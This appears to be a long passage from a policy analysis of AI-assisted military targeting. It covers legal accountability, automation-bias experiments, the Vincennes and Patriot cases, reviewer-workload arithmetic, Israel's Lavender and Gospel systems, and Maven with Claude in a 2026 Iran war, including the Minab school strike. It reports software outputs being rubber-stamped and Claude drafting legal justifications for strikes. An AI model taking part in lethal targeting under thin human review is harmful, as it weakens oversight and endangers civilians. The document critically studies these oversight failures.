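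According to a footnote in the same document, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. An analyst can therefore calculate the blast correctly and still miss the most important error, that the building was never an ammunition store. The analyst must check that the target has been identified, but identifying it is someone else's job.

According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*, studies in 2010 and 2018 urged the military to check its collateral damage estimates against the results of actual strikes. AI could make that comparison much easier, but it could also make the problem worse if engineers train it on old, unchecked estimates.

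The most hurried attacks may get the least analysis. In dynamic targeting, a forward observer or a pilot may make a quick "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded method and want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. The basic course for analysts takes five days. The method does not apply to tank guns and other direct-fire weapons on the ground, or to most aircraft guns, and it does not limit a commander's right of self-defence.

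Procedures that send a decision to a senior commander also depend on working communications. Under the older U.S. Air Force doctrine, airmen should expect enemies to disrupt communications and be ready to fight when cut off from senior decision makers. An armed force has to decide in advance whether a crew that cannot reach the four-star commander may attack the store anyway. If it may, the threshold will no longer ensure senior review in the kind of war for which the Pentagon wants more autonomy.

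### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The April 2026 revision is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders know its contents through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision adds material on reducing harm to civilians and a chapter on the future of targeting. That chapter predicts the shift from humans starting each action to humans monitoring actions that AI starts. It also says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

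The difference matters when people can't keep up with the software. Suppose it proposes 60 actions an hour and the staff can examine 40. The other 20 wait if a person has to start each action, but go ahead unexamined if the software starts them and people monitor. This matters much more if an "action" is firing a missile than if it is sending a drone to take a second look, and the published quotations do not specify what the term covers.

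According to the same account, the doctrine also tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and notes that algorithms can analyse intelligence far faster and on a far larger scale than people can. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The doctrine reportedly calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any, though the overdue revision of the autonomous weapons directive might.

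There are also good arguments for more automation. Bloomberg reports that, under the doctrine, AI is expected to compare data from several sources to corroborate what each shows. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. It could catch a supposed barracks that appears on the map as a school. This seems much safer than using AI to nominate targets, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

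The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes the future rather than current practice. But the department can decide which decisions count as "critical", and it did not promise that the arrangement would last. The U.S. Air Force's targeting doctrine already includes updates from the joint publication, according to the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), so new joint wording can spread quickly into each service's manuals.

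### When the approved target was the wrong one

An attack that kills civilians is not necessarily unlawful. The law judges the people who planned and approved it by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a mistake they made despite taking care is not a crime.

In a variation of the example, the building was a flour store. Software had labelled it an ammunition store because military-type lorries stopped there every night. An analyst accepted the label without opening the footage, which showed bakers loading sacks. The general approved the strike, a pilot carried it out, and twelve people died. We assume that a court would find that the force had failed in its duty to verify the target.

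The pilot is the easiest to excuse. Soldiers must refuse an obviously unlawful order, but an order to bomb an ammunition store looks lawful. The analyst was careless, but the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge before it convicts anyone of a war crime. Armed forces mostly deal with carelessness through their own discipline. Such mistakes were already hard to punish before AI. In October 2015, for example, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, by the charity's count. The hospital was on the no-strike list. US Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, but none of them faced criminal charges, because its investigators found that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

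The general ordered the strike, and according to Bloomberg, the April doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement regardless of any automated tool they use. That duty is clear, but a court would still ask what he knew. If he had heard that the software often mislabelled warehouses and approved the strike without asking for a second source, he would be in far more trouble than if no one had seen the error before.

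The senior officials who review weapons are further removed. They might never have seen this software, because the 2023 directive does not cover it. Even if they had approved it, a prosecutor would probably have to show that they knew it would contribute to a crime. In practice they answer to the president and Congress, who can dismiss or question them only if somebody keeps a record of what they approved.

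American law protects developers well. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can escape liability for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers known to the company but not to the government. The last condition gives a company good reason to disclose a known fault, such as software that mistakes flour for ammunition, but less reason to look for faults, because it has to disclose only what it knows. Courts have also dismissed claims that arise from combat. After an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of victims sued the makers of the ship's air-defence system, and an appeals court rejected the claim in 1992.

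The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the bakers' families do not have to prove which officer made the mistake. Their problem is finding a court that can hear the case. The United States paid the airliner victims' families $61.8 million in a 1996 settlement, without admitting liability. Such payments help the families, but taxpayers bear the cost, which the people who chose the software may not notice.

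### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of crimes he did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court, but it accepts the general principle of command responsibility.

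The rule fits AI badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software cannot form the intent that criminal law requires, and the careless analyst may not have committed a war crime either. If no subordinate committed a crime, the rule does not make the general liable for failing to prevent the disaster.

Lawyers could extend the rule to machines by treating them as subordinates, but it is simpler to treat the software as equipment. An officer who keeps firing a gun that he knows pulls to the left is directly responsible for where the shells land. On this view, what the general should have known about the software's errors matters more than whom he commanded. After the first mistake, if a report about the flour store is on his desk and he approves a strike on the next warehouse on the same evidence, he can no longer easily plead ignorance. A force that does not report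 errors therefore leaves civilians in danger and also protects its commanders from blame.

Published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. A workable standard might require the commander to know the software's tested error rate for that kind of target and to have at least one source independent of the software. If there is no time for either, the commander should refuse the recommendation by default, except in self-defence.

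### Is there a responsibility gap?

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contains the best-known argument that such gaps are unavoidable. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and they cannot predict what it will do once it acts on its own experience. The commander did not order this attack and could not have foreseen it. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who are neither fully controlled by their officers nor fully responsible for their own actions.

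The most persuasive reply is that the commander took a risk. We blame a man who drives with bad brakes even though he could not have predicted which pedestrian he would hit. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it may choose badly can be responsible in the same way for whatever it chooses. Sparrow answers that it becomes less fair to blame the commander as the machine becomes more autonomous. But unless the machine is a moral agent, its autonomy only increases the risk, which is a reason to blame the commander more.

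His argument also depends on a much more independent machine than the one in the flour example. That program had no reasons of its own. It matched a pattern of lorries, and people could have tested, checked or ignored it. The danger with present software is that several people each do a small part badly and none does enough to deserve the whole blame, as in the earlier school bus case. This gap in responsibility is organisational, and a force can narrow it by naming in advance who must know about each risk.

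### The last person in the chain

Naming someone to answer for a strike can also misplace the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a largely automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

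Sparrow fears that we will have nobody to blame and Elish fears that we will blame the wrong person, but both could be right about the same strike. If the law can't hold the officials or the company responsible, and the public wants someone to blame, the analyst who clicked "accept" is the obvious candidate. The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop makes this more likely, because it gives the public someone to blame before a strike has gone wrong.

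Her cases show that this happens, but not how often. Kunduz is a partial counterexample, since a general was among those disciplined. It is also fair to blame the analyst for not looking if she had the footage, ten minutes and the power to reject the label. The prospect of blame may make the next analyst look, but it cannot improve a check that nobody has time to make. The next section considers how little people may notice when they are hurried.

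An investigator needs records to tell the two situations apart. The software should log what it displayed, how long the analyst had it open, and which other sources she could have consulted. The force should also keep the orders that set her workload. If a commander gives an analyst 200 targets to check in an eight-hour shift, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. An investigation into the flour store should then begin with that order.

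## Can a person exercise real judgement in minutes or seconds?

A reviewer with two minutes can catch a mistake that is plain on her screen, but she is much less likely to catch one that she could find only by looking elsewhere. In the flour store case, the bakers appeared only in footage that the analyst never opened.

### What a checker has to do

To check a software recommendation, a person must notice that something needs checking, understand the recommendation and the basis for it, compare it with other evidence, decide, and act while the decision still matters. Approval can take a single click, so a reviewer who skipped the first four steps may leave the same record as one who completed them.

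The table gives examples of how each step can fail.

| Step | Too little time | Too much trust in the machine | Too little practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning passes among forty others | She looks only when the software raises an alarm | She no longer recognises an odd case |
| Understand | She reads the label but not the reason for it | She takes "92% match" to mean a 92% chance that the target is lawful | She cannot tell which sensor the claim came from |
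| Compare | She does not open the footage | She looks for evidence that agrees | She has forgotten how to read a radar track herself |
| Decide | She repeats her last decision | She thinks only a rejection needs a reason | She doubts her own reading |
| Act | The missile has gone before she objects | She assumes the software will stop itself | She fumbles a procedure she last used in training |

People who are short of time work faster and skip information, starting with whatever seems least important, according to research reviewed in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues). They may also stick to one familiar method even when it works badly. A label that a machine gives with high confidence can make all the other evidence seem unimportant, so time pressure and trust in the machine probably do more damage together than either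 does alone.

The effects of lost practice take longer to appear. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that people who leave hard choices to software may become worse at making them, which it calls "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The article also reports a concern that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the machine.

### Trusting a machine too much, or too little

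Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she follows a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when she misses something because the machine did not alert her to it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, warned in a 2004 conference paper that people tend to ignore, or not look for, evidence against a computer's answer, and that deadlines can make this worse. Her paper drew on earlier research and accidents, so it explains the danger but does not measure how common it is in combat. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she extended the warning to who is accountable when software supports a decision. She and Guerlain had also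 analysed control of the Tomahawk cruise missile step by step, and they considered it as important to find the steps that designers should not automate as the ones they should.

An automated aid can cause some errors and still be worth having. *Automation*, an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without such an aid, found that the aid caused errors of omission, but that people who had it did modestly better on the other events. An armed force that removed the software might therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

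Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues tested the effect of a deadline by asking 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to match missiles to missions in five minutes. In one of the two rounds, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to make a new plan. Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would use the automatic planner (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not change significantly.

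Using the planner more was not necessarily a mistake. The best result under pressure came from someone who accepted the automatic plan as good enough and then changed one pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The experiment was small, and trained strike planners might behave differently. The planner's plans always met the hard constraints, so the experiment could not show whether hurried people would notice an unlawful or impossible one.

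### Experiments with AI advice

In the largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to give a first answer. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

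People with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of switching after AI advice. The chance was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people come to understand its limits as they learn more.

These figures measure reliance, not error, because switching was often right. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, little better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice, whatever its source. The relationship between knowledge and reliance may hold for soldiers, but the percentages are weak evidence of how trained air-defence crews would behave.

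Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, their statistical model predicts switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

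The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and took the test three years later. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for this and for background in AI. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). That is sensible if such descriptions are honest, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

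Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which gives roughly 519, close to the 516 trials the paper counts.

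In both experiments the AI was wrong about half the time. A weapon or targeting program that inaccurate would be useless, so one in service would be right far more often, which can make its mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The cadets' survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not test how people perform in the tenth hour of a shift.

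*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. In its two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. The abstract, as given in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

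*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the gap. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but says this is a single study with clear limitations.

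These participants are much more like real users than the students or the civilians were. But the comparison measured which adviser they preferred. It didn't measure how many bad targets they would stop, since people who trust human analysts more than software can still fail to check either. They may also have taken more care because researchers were watching and nobody would die if they took too long. That may be one reason the result is so different from reports, some of them disputed, of very short reviews in Gaza.

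In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), an Australian team including Boshuijzen-van Burken and Baker had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled people and objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. This result applies better to infantrymen than to intelligence analysts, who often can't see the target themselves and have only reports and pictures that somebody else collected.

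None of this shows that officers generally obey machines or that they generally resist them. The most useful missing experiment would have experienced reviewers check several hundred cases in a shift, using software that is right 95% of the time, and count how many of the software's errors they catch in the first and last hours.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes later, and all 290 people on the airliner died. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

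US Navy investigators compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The investigators thought stress had led people to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The crew had intelligence that F-14s were operating from Bandar Abbas, and they were already under fire from the gunboats.

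Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. That seems too simple, because Aegis had recorded the altitude and the code, but people still had to work out what the aircraft was. The ship's large displays did not show whether it was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive altitudes on a small screen to see that it was climbing. The crew got this comparison wrong, although the correct readings were a few feet away.

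The captain was "in the loop", since the launch depended on his decision. His authority did not protect the passengers, because the reports reaching him were wrong and he had very little time to question them.

Better displays could have made the contradiction easier to see. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues later tested experienced US Navy tactical officers in demanding coastal scenarios and found that existing systems served them badly and that they periodically lost track of what was happening around the ship. The team designed displays to help officers recognise familiar situations and test explanations for unfamiliar ones, and studied the displays with eight expert officers. Such a display might show a frightened crew that an aircraft is climbing away from an attack position, so that they do not have to work it out themselves.

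### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system that uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because units normally relied on the automatic settings.

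The computer classified the returning Tornado as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery. The jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

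The crew could therefore follow their training fully and still kill two allies. The missing reply was independent evidence that seemed to confirm the threat. But a broken transponder, which the inquiry thought the most likely explanation, produces the same silence as an enemy missile, so the missing reply did little to show whether the threat was real.

John Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues (CNAS, 2017) that the work automation leaves to people can be hard to prepare for and perform, and that lessons from older systems apply directly to newer ones. A Patriot operator may watch correct classifications for weeks and then have a minute to recognise a false one, with almost no practice at this from ordinary duty.

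*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as a case study in how organisational policies and procedures contribute to bias. In 1988 the Aegis crew of the *Vincennes* misread good data, and in 2003 Patriot crews accepted a bad classification. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have helped the *Vincennes* crew, but it would not have helped the Patriot crews. The crews in both cases needed a quick way to test what they already believed.

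### From 200 nominations to 1,200

Missile crews are short of time because the threat is close. A targeting staff can create its own shortage by accepting more nominations than it can check. Suppose four reviewers each work ten hours a day, 2,400 minutes in total, and software nominates 200 targets a day. The reviewers have 12 minutes for each target. Suppose also that 10% of the nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch 80% of those. All these rates are invented.

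The number of wrong targets they approve is the number of nominations, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of errors the reviewers miss:

200 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4

New software then nominates 1,200 targets a day and is just as accurate. The same reviewers have two minutes for each and catch only 30% of the errors:

1,200 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 84

The number of nominations has risen sixfold, but wrong approvals have risen 21-fold because the reviewers also miss 3.5 times as large a share of the errors. If they approve every correct nomination, the share of approvals that are wrong rises from about 2% to about 7%.

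With two-minute checks, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 0.5% to bring wrong approvals back down to four a day. Hiring more reviewers, for a total of 24, would restore the 12 minutes for each nomination, but the staff would still approve 24 wrong targets a day because they would be checking six times as many nominations.

New software may come with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system with only 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But some people in the larger cell presumably noticed errors in the files they handled, even if checking was not their main job.

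### What can protect the judgement

**Limits set in advance** let people do the hardest thinking when they have time for it. For example, a commander can decide on Monday that any attack on a building within 300 metres of a clinic needs her approval, so a reviewer on Thursday only has to measure the distance. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany have proposed a presumption that strikes aided by AI software are illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that an enemy might respond by placing soldiers among civilians.

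Limits set in advance fail in situations that the people who set them did not imagine, or when the software wrongly reports that a target meets them. The Patriot's classification criteria were limits of this kind, and the Tornado met them. Commanders therefore need to check the limits against recent cases, and operators need permission to stop when something does not fit, even if the target appears to meet every limit.

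**A cap on volume** is the most direct answer to the example. If the staff accept only 200 nominations a day, wrong approvals go back to four. The other 1,000 nominations wait, which is tolerable for a bridge but not for rocket launchers that will fire tonight. Someone also has to choose the 200, and if the software ranks them, the ranking needs checking too. The same number of files can also take different amounts of time, since ten crowded apartment blocks take longer to check than ten isolated radars. A minimum time for each type of target would be better, though it cannot stop a tired reviewer from leaving a file open while she does something else.

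Shereshevsky gives another reason for a cap. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find or attack them all. Software may remove that limit, so civilian deaths could rise a great deal even if every target were correct. Careful review would not prevent this, because reviewers would correctly conclude that each target was lawful.

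**A second check**, like a repeated safety review, works only if it is independent. If two checkers each catch 30% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 49% of the errors would get past both, so in the example 59 wrong targets would get through instead of 84. But this doubles the reviewer-hours. If the same four people have to do both checks, each check gets one minute, and two checks catch more than a single two-minute check only if a one-minute check catches more than about 16% of the errors.

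The two checkers should not see each other's answers, and at least one should start from evidence that the software did not use. Otherwise both may accept the same cropped picture, each assuming that the other looked more closely. In an emergency there may be no time to ask a second checker. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* later said he had judged the Iranian airliner to be no threat, but the *Vincennes* still fired on it.

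**Showing uncertainty** helps if the reviewer learns from it what to look for next. "Probably an ammunition store, but no picture since Tuesday" is more useful than "87%". The West Point results suggest that trained users respond to statements about how well an adviser has been tested. But a program can be confidently wrong in a place unlike its training data, and its confidence figure then misleads reviewers who trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The Israeli experiments do not settle the question, because greater willingness to approve AI recommendations is an improvement only when the recommendations are right.

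A commander can insert known errors to measure what share her reviewers catch. Airports test screeners the same way, with false images of weapons. Suppose she adds 50 false nominations over several days and the staff catch 15. The estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%, which is enough to show that the true rate is far below 80%. She can then reduce the volume of nominations before a real mistake kills somebody.

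Testing reviewers with false targets is dangerous because one that they approve could reach a pilot. A separate team has to remove it, and the software should block any weapon from being assigned to it. The tests also cover only the errors that their designers thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. Air-defence crews cannot safely be tested this way on live duty, so they need to practise in simulators, with enough false classifications that they get used to disagreeing with the machine.

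Not firing when time runs out is a suitable default for most planned strikes. A reviewer who has not finished leaves the target off the list, and the usual drawback is delay. This default also removes the temptation to approve a file because the shift is ending. It fails when delay is dangerous, such as when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship and holding fire would leave the crew undefended.

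No single default can suit every threat, because the right one depends heavily on what else the approaching object could be. A rough calculation, which is not a legal test, illustrates this. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile. Suppose a missile left alone would kill ten people on average, and the object is otherwise a jet with a crew of two. If we count every life equally and assume that firing always works, firing saves more lives when 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 17%. If the alternative is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is about 97%.

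The probability also depends on what is flying nearby. Suppose one object in 1,000 is an anti-radar missile and the rest are friendly jets, and the computer correctly labels 99% of the missiles but also labels 1% of the jets as missiles. Only about 9% of the objects it labels as missiles would then be missiles, which is below the 17% needed to fire. Over Iraq in 2003, many coalition aircraft were flying and the Iraqi air force hardly flew, so a crew that knew only the computer's accuracy would have trusted its alarms far too much.

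An armed force could tell crews to fire at an incoming ballistic missile unless somebody objects, and to hold fire against an aircraft unless somebody confirms that it is hostile. These defaults are sensible, and the automatic defences of ships and bases in many countries depend on something like the first. The 2023 directive would exempt most of those defences from senior review. But to apply either default, the crew has to know which kind of object it is facing, and the computer classified the Tornado, an aircraft, as a missile.

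## What happened when AI helped select targets in recent wars?

No armed force seems to have published figures on how often people caught AI's mistakes in a war, though experiments can measure this. Outsiders know about its use in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine mainly from unnamed officers, leaks from an unpublished inquiry, and soldiers who talk to reporters. The software did a different job in each war. In Gaza it reportedly proposed people and buildings to attack. In the war with Iran it helped American staff list and rank targets. In Ukraine it mostly steers drones to targets that a pilot has already picked.

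### Lavender and the Gospel

Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, which then began bombing Gaza. Six months later, the English-language +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), about a system of that name that the Israeli military used to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine identified only by initials.

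The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, using signs such as sharing a chat group with one or changing phones often. +972 Magazine reported that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war. A second system, called Habsora or "the Gospel", proposed buildings to bomb. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when somebody on Lavender's list went home, according to The Conversation.

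Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why it had marked a person or reading the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account of their own work, and +972 did not publish a log or written order that would show how common such brief checks were.

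Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 12 minutes each, the time reviewers had in the earlier example before their workload rose, it would take 7,400 hours. A large intelligence staff could have done the longer reviews over several weeks, so if the reviews took only 20 seconds, somebody probably chose to make them that short.

The error rate of about 10% reportedly comes from the army's own test. Around two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand, judged that about 90% had links to Hamas, and approved the lists for general use. If they checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 wrongly marked people out of 37,000. This range doesn't estimate wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate also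 depends on what counts as a link. If staff accepted a police officer or a fighter's driver as linked to Hamas, more than 10% of those listed could have been people the law protected from attack.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

Lavender itself made an error when it marked a man who was not a fighter. The officers said this could happen when a civilian had the same name as a militant, or when a militant gave his phone to a relative.

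When nobody caught that mistake, the human check was at fault. Confirming that a target is male catches a woman listed by mistake, but misses every civilian man. Spending a full minute on that check would not help, because it would still not show whether the man belongs to Hamas. The officers also said that hours could pass between an alert that a man was home and the strike, and that sometimes nobody checked again, so some bombs killed a family after the target had left.

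Army commanders set the limit on civilian harm. According to the officers, in the first weeks the army allowed strikes on junior militants even when it expected them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and it accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior militant commanders. These deaths would have occurred even if the target list had contained no errors.

An invented example shows how much the limit can matter. Suppose the air force bombs 100 marked men at home, and each strike also kills five civilian bystanders. Ten of the marked men are themselves civilians. The 90 correct strikes kill 450 civilians, and the ten mistaken ones kill 60, including the ten men wrongly marked. Perfect software or perfect checking would prevent those 60 deaths. The other 450, about 88% of the 510 civilian deaths, depend on the decision to attack men in their homes and on the number of deaths commanders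 would accept.

### The Israeli denial and later reporting

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It said Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack, and that it had no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict who was one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and staff to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the results were advisory and people made the key decisions.

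Much of the statement describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. But they directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and other evidence favours the officers on that point. In a 2023 lecture, also reported by the Guardian, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how software had ranked people by their resemblance to known Hamas members during the fighting of 2021. He added that people made the decisions.

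In December 2024, The New York Times published a largely separate investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. It also found that the military had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven AI system to find new ones. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had followed the law. The investigation is good evidence for the claims about permitted harm and the scale of AI use, but much weaker evidence for the 20-second and 10% figures, which still depend on +972's sources.

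Less is public about the Gospel. +972 reported that it generates targets "almost automatically". The military wrote on its website in 2023 that the aim was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. Such a match is reassuring only if the person makes the identification before seeing the recommendation. Otherwise, a complete match could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

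Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 33,000 deaths by April 2024, without separating fighters from civilians. The campaign killed a great many civilians. No public record seems to connect particular deaths to Lavender or the Gospel, so nobody outside the military can say how many civilians died because software proposed the wrong target.

### Maven before the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, grew out of it. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped find them. Airwars, a British group that monitors harm from air strikes, calls this the first such American statement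 about individual strikes.

The published comparisons of staff and speed, such as 20 people matching the work of more than 2,000, measure output, not accuracy. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers managed 84% and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow. Maven can still help if somebody checks every object it finds.

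When the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Maven also included Anthropic's model Claude, although the president had ordered agencies the day before to stop using the company's products. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from a finished argument for a strike may be less likely to look for reasons against it.

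American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Accounts differ on how many came from the software. Military Times says the software generated hundreds of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, was one of the first day's targets. The Intercept (2026) reports that Bellingcat, which investigates attacks using public images, identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States was using in this war. According to later accounts, two missiles hit the site.

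Estimates of the death toll differ slightly. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Minab prosecutor's final figure was 156, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. UN and Iranian officials had earlier given a figure of at least 168. Airwars reports in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it spent months collecting the victims' names and ages from public sources. The evidence for the scale of the harm therefore does not come only from the Iranian government.

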